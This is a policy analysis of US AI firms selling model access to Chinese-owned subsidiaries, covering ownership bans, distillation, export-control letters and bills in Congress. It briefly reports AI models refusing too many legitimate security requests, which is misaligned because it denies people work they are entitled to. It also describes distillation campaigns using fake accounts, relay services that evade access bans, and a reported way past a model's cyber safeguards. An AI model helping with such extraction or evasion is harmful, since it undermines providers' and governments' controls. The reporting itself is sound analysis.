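On 18 November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that ByteDance was in advanced talks to add about $500 million to its Azure contract, mainly for OpenAI models. OpenAI had complained again in recent months about Chinese companies distilling its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's summary, *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). The Information did not report that ByteDance itself had distilled OpenAI's models.

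The House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, reacted the same day. It announced in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), that it had asked Microsoft to brief members of both parties. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, objected that Microsoft, which has large contracts with the Pentagon, was "playing both sides" of the AI race. The committee has no power to block the sale, but it can embarrass a company that depends on federal contracts, which may be enough to delay a sale.

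吕 (2026) reported in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that the deal was still incomplete on 19 November and that ByteDance had not responded to questions. According to the same report, Microsoft believed ByteDance used OpenAI's models mainly for tasks such as software development. It is not clear whether Microsoft has given the committee its briefing or answered it in public.

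ByteDance was losing other ways to get American computing power at the time. Banks had paused work on a $480 million loan that would have let Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* had noted in the summer that ByteDance was also moving more of its AI work to Chinese chips. A company that can no longer easily rent American chips has more reason to pay for a finished model.

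A contract of that size could also exceed the threshold in the November rule on remote access, which is equal to about 758 of Nvidia's H100s. At $3 an hour each, renting that many H100s would cost about $20 million a year. If Microsoft served most of a $500 million contract from one data centre in Singapore, it would very probably use more chips than that. This would matter only if the rule covers API requests, which is unsettled.

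### What a provider can see

The sellers' argument is persuasive for buyers with a narrow purpose. Suppose a Chinese-owned online shop in Singapore signs a contract to use a model to answer customers. The provider can expect mostly questions about late parcels in a handful of Asian languages, with a rush during sales. If the account starts sending thousands of university-level maths problems and asking for full working, the provider has good reason to call the customer. It would have no such baseline for an impostor using hundreds of small accounts.

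It is much weaker for a company that buys the model for software development. Such a company has legitimate reasons to send huge numbers of difficult, varied problems, and the developer of a rival model would want to collect the worked solutions. The provider can read the question and the answer but cannot see whether an engineer who used the answer to fix a program also saved it for training. As Ford and Hawkins reported, no provider can completely prevent customers from using OpenAI's models to help build their own.

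The volume of requests may not reveal copying either. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, in a single campaign, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At an assumed five cents each, those exchanges would cost about $1.4 million, or 7% of what TikTok reportedly paid for OpenAI models in one month of 2024. In an account that large, a copying effort on the same scale could look like a normal rise in use.

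Besides reading requests, a provider could bar a group's model developers from using the subsidiary's account, or reserve the right to inspect the group's training data. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed whether their contracts contain such terms. Most large companies would resist an inspection by a competitor, and the Chinese government might well object too.

In June, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba, one of Asia's largest technology groups, and told the US government. If those users were customers it had approved, this is the only known example of its safeguards working on this kind of customer. The response counts in OpenAI's favour, because a seller interested only in revenue would have had reasons to ignore what it noticed.

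OpenAI suspended the account only after delivering the answers that worried it, and the suspension does not retrieve them. One detection also does not show how many similar efforts went unnoticed. The public learned of the suspension only because the Financial Times was asking about the sales, so there may or may not have been others. OpenAI could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how many Chinese-owned customers it has approved, how many it has suspended and on what sort of evidence.

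OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba's affiliates did not bind Microsoft, which sells AI models through Azure. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group, which was buying models from Microsoft in the month of the suspension. Whether Ant counts as "affiliated" depends on how broadly the word is defined. There is no sign that Ant misused the models.

### The sellers' commercial interest

All three sellers make money from this trade, which is a reason to want evidence beyond their assurances. OpenAI has the most obvious need for the revenue. It made an operating loss of $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, according to an article published by Singapore's Economic Development Board. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said in the same article that the company was profitable in most markets by gross margin, meaning customers there paid more than it cost to serve them. If so, each additional business customer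 in Singapore helps pay for research and data centres. Fortune described the Asia-Pacific region as a "massive untapped customer base" for American AI companies.

Selling also carries a risk for OpenAI, though. It would be the first to suffer if a customer used its models' answers to build a cheaper rival, so it has a strong motive to catch this practice, known as distillation. Google is in much the same position with its own models. Microsoft's motive is weaker. Because it holds a large stake in OpenAI, it would lose something if a Chinese company copied the models, but in the meantime it keeps one of its largest AI customers. That may partly explain why OpenAI wants stricter policing on Azure than Microsoft has been willing to provide. OpenAI may also simply resent losing the sale, since ByteDance's money goes to Microsoft first. The February statement did not include how much of such revenue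 OpenAI receives.

OpenAI and Google have less to lose from some of the other harms that worry the US government. If a customer's parent company used a model to help the Chinese armed forces, the harm would fall mainly on the United States and its allies. Only if that use were discovered might the two companies suffer damage to their reputations and perhaps to their standing in Congress.

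## The case for refusing customers by ownership

Anthropic refuses the kind of customer that OpenAI and Google accepted in Singapore. The kind of monitoring OpenAI relies on doesn't show where a model's answers go once the customer has them, or what the customer's parent company will do later. A provider can at least try to find out who owns a customer before selling to it.

### Anthropic's rule

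In 2025 Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese-owned companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners in China or another unsupported country, "regardless of where they operate". This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The ban also covers customers that reach Claude through another company's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

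OpenAI had cut off users in China a year before Anthropic barred Chinese-owned entities, so the new element was the ownership test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nevertheless described Anthropic's ban as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI, as calling it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company.

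Anthropic's main reason was that companies under Chinese control can be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and such orders are hard to resist, whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation or to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military.

The legal argument reasonably answers OpenAI's objection about nationality, because it doesn't require the customer to have done anything wrong. A subsidiary might use a model blamelessly for years before its parent receives an order. But the danger depends on what the subsidiary would have to hand over. Anthropic's rule treats a shop with stored answers about late parcels the same as a team that has used Claude to find security flaws, although an intelligence service would gain little from the shop's records and rather more from the team's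 work.

Anthropic also gave a partly commercial reason, which was that Chinese companies could use its models to compete with American and allied companies. It expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" from the ban, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, and rivals could pick up the customers it turned away. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for strong export controls. If those controls came to cover model access, OpenAI and Google would lose these customers too, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in a law that copies its policy. But it gave up the revenue ten months before the Singapore sales became public, when no law required it to. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the whole policy, though a company that wants influence in Washington might think it worth the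 lost revenue.

The ban was still in place in late 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its Supported Regions Policy part of every business contract and require customers to help Anthropic verify their identity. An updated policy took effect on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, it excludes people and businesses in unsupported areas, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas. That description doesn't include the 50% figure, which comes from the 2025 announcement.

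### How to measure ownership

A direct stake is easy to understand. If a group in Hangzhou holds 60% of a Singapore company's shares, the company exceeds Anthropic's ownership limit.

An indirect stake passes through other companies, and there is more than one way to count it. Suppose the Hangzhou group owns 60% of a holding company, which in turn owns 60% of a Singapore software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the group's share of the firm's profits:

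0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%

By that method, the firm falls below the threshold. The alternative is to check each company in the chain in turn. The group owns a majority of the holding company, so the holding company counts as Chinese. The holding company owns a majority of the software firm, so the firm counts as Chinese too. The US Treasury uses this method for sanctions, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data for such checks. It is a better guide to control, because the group can outvote the other shareholders at each step. Anthropic's announcement covers indirect stakes but doesn't specify a method.

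A Chinese company can also control a business without owning most of it. It may do so with 40% of the shares if the other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote, or if an agreement lets it appoint most of the directors. Anthropic's wording on control is broad enough to cover such cases. It may also cover a joint venture split 50–50, which "more than 50%" leaves out.

Shareholders' nationality would be a poor guide to whether the largest groups are Chinese. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and investors all over the world hold their shares. Anthropic avoids this problem by looking at where an owner is headquartered.

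### Four customers in Singapore

Suppose four businesses in Singapore apply to two providers for API accounts. One provider restricts customers by location, refusing those in mainland China but accepting those in Singapore. The other also restricts them by ownership, as Anthropic does.

| Customer | Restriction by location | Restriction by ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese group | Accepted | Refused |
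| A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds 40% | Accepted | Accepted, unless the Chinese partner controls it |
| A start-up whose Chinese founders live in Singapore, with no Chinese parent | Accepted | Accepted |
| An independent Singaporean reseller | Accepted | Accepted, if the provider approves the resale |

The first provider accepts all four because it considers only where they are. If it wants to keep its models away from Chinese AI developers, it fails to exclude the subsidiary, which may share managers and engineers with such a developer. It also refuses customers that pose no such risk, such as the Shanghai office of a German carmaker. Anthropic would refuse that office too, because it applies an ownership rule in addition to a location rule.

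The second provider refuses the subsidiary without asking how it would use the model, which is a mistake if the subsidiary only runs an online shop. Anthropic's policy, as worded, would also exclude Tencent's Riot Games, although nothing about the studio suggests a military tie. Anthropic could reply that it cannot reliably tell harmless subsidiaries from the others, and that a wrongly refused shop can buy a model from another provider.

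The joint venture, with its 40% Chinese stake, is harder to classify. The Chinese partner probably controls it if a dozen passive funds hold the other 60%, but probably doesn't if a single Singaporean company does. A second Chinese investor with 15% would bring the Chinese total to 55%, and Anthropic's use of the word "companies" suggests that it would add the two stakes. Even a partner without control may have engineers working inside the venture, who could pass on the AI's answers as easily as a subsidiary's staff could. A majority threshold therefore addresses Anthropic's worry about government orders better than its worry about copying.

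The start-up should pass, because its founders are people, not companies headquartered in China. Its status could change if Chinese funds bought most of it, or if a founder moved to Hangzhou and ran it from there. A provider that checked ownership only when the start-up opened its account would miss either change.

Neither restriction does much to address resellers, because their customers are the ones who will use the model. Anthropic's contract forbids reselling without its approval or helping someone else do so. Even approved sellers must apply the policy to their own customers. Microsoft, which offers Claude on its cloud platform, tells customers that Anthropic's regional policy may apply to them.

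### Enforcement since July 2026

Several large Chinese companies had evaded the ban by the summer of 2026. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Ant Group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without authorisation. ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies had gained access through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

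In early July Anthropic stepped up its efforts to close these routes. It targeted "transfer station" services, which relay requests from China to accounts overseas, and said it was working with partners to find and ban accounts that broke its rules. It called itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies". According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Anthropic also acknowledged that the ban was hard to enforce.

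The ownership test can't screen the personal subscriptions, because the buyer on record is an individual rather than a company with owners. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, and its *Identity verification on Claude* says that a user may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. These checks make it harder to run accounts under false names, but they don't reveal who employs the user or who owns the employer.

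*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese account of Claude's bans, cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which attributes about 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers that it later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. 袁 assumes that Chinese users contributed a good part of it, but the figure covers every kind of violation and is not broken down by country. It does suggest that Anthropic often receives customers' money for some time before deciding that it should not have served them. A company with a strict policy can therefore still profit from breaches, at least until it finds them.

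Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. An error rate is hard to infer from these figures, because people who have a weak case or can open another account may not appeal. Many of the bans will have been unrelated to China. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who hid his location for over a year, then lost his account because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18.

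Identity checks have also brought complaints from people who may have done nothing wrong. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users had lost access after showing Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. EconoTimes found the cause equally unclear for holders of Chinese passports, some of whom said Anthropic had closed their accounts after a check, while others passed and kept using Claude.

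These are users' own accounts, and some may have left out other reasons for a ban. If Anthropic closed accounts because of a passport, it went beyond its published policy, which concerns where people are and who controls their company. The start-up in the example would then be at risk, because its founders satisfy the ownership rule but would show a Chinese passport at an identity check. OpenAI's complaint about "nationality alone" would be fair against that practice, though it is only partly fair against the ownership rule.

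### The cost of checking

To find out who owns a company, a provider usually starts with an official register, which may list only the direct shareholders. If one of them is a holding company in a place where ownership records aren't public, the provider has to ask the customer for documents and judge whether to believe them. Shares can also be registered to a nominee, who holds them for somebody else.

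A supplier of AI servers can afford to investigate a buyer's ownership on a sale worth millions of dollars. That makes less sense for an API account that spends $50 a month, so a provider would probably investigate its largest customers and rely on a declaration from the rest, who could lie. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba averaged only about 1,150 exchanges per fake account, so every account may have looked too unimportant for an ownership check.

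Ownership checks therefore work best on customers like those the Financial Times asked about, which are known subsidiaries that apply under their own names and want large contracts. Anthropic depends on the same monitoring as OpenAI to catch impostors.

### The government's 50% rule

The US government adopted an ownership test on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic did. Until then, when BIS blacklisted a company, the restrictions generally didn't apply to its subsidiaries, as the law firm Fenwick explains. BIS's new Affiliates Rule extended them to any foreign company in which listed parties held 50% or more. BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury's rule for sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

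The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. In one of Kharon's examples, two companies on the Entity List hold 35% and 15% of a third company, which is enough to restrict it. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, and a large minority stake is only a warning sign that an exporter should look more closely.

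Under the BIS rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake. If it can't, it must get a licence before going ahead. Supporters thought the rule was overdue. Kit Conklin, a former adviser to the House committee on China, told Axios (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*) that it would stop sales to some of the worst violators of export controls. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm lobbies for technology companies, warned that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records" while foreign competitors moved ahead. Thea Kendler, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, pointed out that companies would have to do the checks even if they had no business with China.

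BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by about 245, Thomson Reuters reported. That small number understates the rule's burden, because an exporter has to investigate a customer's owners before it knows whether it needs a licence.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, with an automatic return a year later (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Days before that deadline, the government extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026. Its return may depend on the trade talks, but Anthropic's policy was never part of the trade deal.

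Even if the rule had been in force, it would not by itself have stopped the Singapore sales. It applies to companies owned by parties that are on the Entity List or BIS's separate list of military end users, or that are under certain Treasury sanctions. It does not cover a subsidiary whose parent is only on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Adding the parent to the Entity List would not be enough either, as long as API access does not count as an export.

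BIS's chip rules use a test much closer to Anthropic's, based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters rather than on a list. That test covers the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A government that wanted to apply Anthropic's policy to every American provider could start from it.

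## The case for government control of access to AI models

Anthropic can refuse to sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but it can't stop OpenAI from selling to it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favours controls that would bind every American seller. He regards export controls as the most effective tool for slowing China's AI progress, according to The Next Web, and argues that Chinese companies should not get the most advanced models, regardless of where they log in.

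This rule would apply only to the most capable models. A Chinese-owned shop in Singapore could still buy access to a weaker model to answer questions about late parcels, so the rule would shut out fewer harmless customers than a ban on every product. It would also need regular revision. The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for model weights at a fixed amount of training computation, and as developers train on more chips, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer among the most capable.

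### A refused customer can go to a rival

If the customers that Anthropic shut out in 2025 moved to OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, the ban cost Anthropic revenue without keeping American AI from them. Any seller considering a similar ban faces the same problem. The companies could agree to refuse the same customers, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic has pressed the US government for broader export controls on AI software, which would bind its rivals too.

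Members of Congress have mostly argued about chips. Representative Michael Lawler told colleagues that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to Chinese companies "simply renting what they can't buy". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, extends the argument to models, contending that China gets round the chip controls by distilling closed American models instead of training its own.

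Customers cut off by a US rule could still use Chinese models, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all build their own. McGuire's argument therefore depends on American models being good enough that losing them would hurt these customers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has only once forced a developer to restrict access to its models, and the order was aimed at hacking. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected institutions. Fable was for general use, with safeguards meant to block most such work.

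The directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce sends such letters fairly often to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers, and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter is much quicker than a regulation, and this one took effect the same day.

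Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. In the letter he mentioned that danger and gave China and Russia as examples, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

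Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, traces the order to an American company that had warned officials about a way past the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. The government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the danger was as small as Anthropic believed.

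#### Who lost access

Lutnick cited a regulation about a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Anthropic's early-access programme. The order applied equally to them and to anyone in China.

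Hoefer (2026) explained in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Americans lost access because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

A rule like the one McGuire favours should be easier to follow than one that depends on every user's nationality. A provider would need to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which it can check for a large business account. The June shutdown is therefore weak evidence that a rule about Chinese companies would cut off everybody else. Personal subscriptions would still be a problem, as they are for Anthropic's own ban.

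The order would not have affected the Singapore sales. It required a licence to supply Anthropic's two models to Alibaba's subsidiary, which Anthropic already refused to serve, and left OpenAI and Google free to supply theirs.

#### How the government eased the restrictions

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos, but not for users of Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Organisations named in an annex could use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the organisations as US ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

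Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Exporting either model no longer required a licence, he wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to Moon (2026), *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

The withdrawal came with conditions, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

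#### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's new models went through a milder version of this. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models led by Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI proposed the names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

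OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and there was no licence requirement. But Anthropic had lost the use of two models overnight two weeks earlier, so OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse. The company also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". OpenAI then set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

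Commerce had withdrawn its controls on Mythos and Fable on 30 June, so The Next Web's July account of the Singapore sales was out of date when it listed them as models that the rules still blocked. The account also listed GPT-5.6, which had been subject to a request rather than a rule and was due for general release at about the time the sales became public.

There is no sign that Commerce has reimposed any of these restrictions. Anthropic's commitments and Lutnick's warning remain. An executive order of 2 June also directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release. None of this prevents OpenAI or Google from selling to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

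### The proposals in Congress

A statute would be harder to reverse than a letter, but most of the bills Congress considered in 2026 would not have affected the sales.

| Bill | What it deals with | Latest known stage | Would it have covered the Singapore sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of US items over a network | Passed the House in January 2026 | Only if BIS used the new power to regulate model access |
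| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Copying of closed American models | Cleared a House committee in April 2026 | No, but it could punish a buyer that copied a model |
| AI Overwatch Act | Licences to sell advanced chips to China | Proposed for the Senate's defence bill | No, chips only |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported chips | Proposed for the Senate's defence bill | No, chips only |
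| MATCH Act | Allies' exports to Chinese chipmakers | Proposed for the Senate's defence bill | No, chipmaking equipment only |

#### Remote access

Lawler's Remote Access Security Act comes closest to what McGuire wants. It would extend export controls to remote access, meaning a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In mid-November, Tang still described the bill only as having passed the House.

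The bill would give BIS a power but would not require BIS to use it on models. Its sponsors had rented chips in mind, but BIS could perhaps treat a hosted model as an item under US jurisdiction, just as a chip in a Texas data centre is. BIS could then write a rule requiring OpenAI to get a licence before serving a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore. Until it did, the sales would stay legal. BIS has since restricted the rental of chips overseas through its November rule on data centres, without waiting for the bill.

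#### The July push on chips

The Singapore sales became public as senators were trying to attach several China measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Banks's office republished on 15 July, said that the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts would be part of a package of amendments. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, but none of the three acts concerns the use of a finished model.

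*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. A month later, Tang still described the ideas behind all three bills as proposals.

Moolenaar and Gottheimer also have a bill that would stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three also sell access to finished models, but the bill is about computing power, so it would not have covered the Singapore sales.

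#### Distillation

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish the copying of American models instead of restricting their sale. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The bill would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. The government could then put them on the Entity List or sanction them.

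If the assessment found that Alibaba had run the fake accounts Anthropic complained of, sanctions could end OpenAI's sales to the group, though an Entity List entry alone would not. If the Treasury froze Alibaba's property, American companies would generally have to stop dealing with it and with any subsidiary in which it owned at least half, including one in Singapore. The bill could therefore end sales to one group, but only after the government had found it responsible for copying.

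The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, supports legislation but thinks the bill defines extraction too broadly because it relies heavily on breaches of providers' terms of service. Providers write those terms and can change them. If OpenAI and Google had different terms, the same conduct could count as an attack on one and ordinary use of the other, so the companies' policies would still partly determine whom the government punished.

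There is no sign that the bill has become law, but the government can act without it in some cases. In March, IAPS suggested that the government consider using the Entity List and a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property.

#### The House committees' report

On 20 November, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes its subject as American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, so it was mainly about trade in the other direction, from China to the United States.

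The contents list published by the House Homeland Security Committee groups the report's recommendations under five headings. Four cover American alternatives to Chinese models, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, and lasting rules agreed with allies. The other, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", is the closest to the Singapore case. It matches the foreword's accusation that Chinese developers use proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. A subsidiary that buys from OpenAI under its own name does neither unless it breaks its contract, so penalties for illicit extraction would not apply to an approved customer that kept to the terms, whereas McGuire would refuse that customer anyway.

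### Is answering a request an export?

The June letter treated access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. Mayer Brown calls this interpretation novel. BIS's old advisory opinions on remote computing supported the opposite view, and they were still on its website at the end of June. The firm also argues that members of Congress would not be trying to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

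Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* has the fullest discussion. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release of technology, because the technology is not revealed. On that reasoning, the model stays in the data centre and only its answer crosses the border.

Commerce could reply that distillation changes this. If a customer can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough of its answers, then selling answers gradually transfers that ability to the customer. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is less helpful for a customer in Singapore, because sending object code abroad is an export.

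The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that a particular answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This might cover instructions for making a restricted chipmaking part but not a translated contract, so the theory better supports restricting a few dangerous answers than banning a customer. It also does not match the June letter, which was about the models rather than their answers.

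The Treasury already uses sanctions to bar some cloud services to Russia, but it may not be able to restrict access to AI models in the same way. The main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include an AI's answers.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The legal doubt is mainly about whether officials can act under existing law. Congress could remove much of it by passing Lawler's bill, though a First Amendment challenge might survive.

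### Letters, requests and published rules

Even people who want some government control disliked how it worked in June. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the United States had acquired an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a refused company cannot tell whether officials treated it the same way as its competitors. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that members of both parties had demanded to know the order's legal basis.

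Anthropic also wants a law. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A published rule about companies with Chinese parents could meet most of that standard, because sellers could work out in advance whom they had to refuse. The hard part would be deciding which models count as the most advanced, which would still require some discretion from officials.

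### Allied users

Axios reported that the loss of Mythos weakened the cyber defences of US allies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Gordon that this was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore French, Canadian and Chinese alternatives in response.

In August, senators made a similar complaint in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), warning that buyers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can cut off American ones without notice. The letter adds that American developers may overcorrect. After an OpenAI model breached one company, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests.

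Supporters of controls can reasonably answer that the June order did harm because it was sudden and covered every foreigner. A rule announced in advance and limited to companies with Chinese parents would not affect a Japanese bank's access. The bank might still worry that a government able to exclude Chinese customers could add others later. A statute listing the excluded countries would reassure it more than a promise from the Commerce Secretary.

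### What the provider would stop seeing

OpenAI could tell the government about suspected distillation by users affiliated with Alibaba because it was monitoring them. If the law required OpenAI to refuse all such users, and some came back under other names, the government would learn less about what Chinese companies were trying to do with American models.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a ban would not end this kind of reporting. Anthropic refused to serve Chinese-owned companies and still reported the campaign of fake accounts to senators. But it first had to work out who was behind the accounts, whereas OpenAI would already know the customer's name from the contract.

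BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, so government control need not mean refusing every sale. It could let a provider serve a Chinese-owned shop as long as the provider kept records, barred resale and reported suspicious requests. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the June order included a duty to report malicious activity. Such licences would preserve some of the visibility that OpenAI values, and would apply the same conditions to Google and Microsoft. But BIS would need enough staff to handle the applications, and customers would have to wait for a decision.

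### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to use American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November rule on data centres, it repeated a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". A bill from Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Pete Ricketts would go further by creating a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026).

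These aims do not necessarily conflict with McGuire's. The government could subsidise a ministry in an allied country and refuse a subsidiary of Tencent in the same city. The aims conflict more over the subsidiaries, because each one that builds its products on an American model is a customer that a Chinese developer has not won. An official who cares mostly about market share would want sales to the subsidiaries to continue, while one who fears copying would want them to stop.

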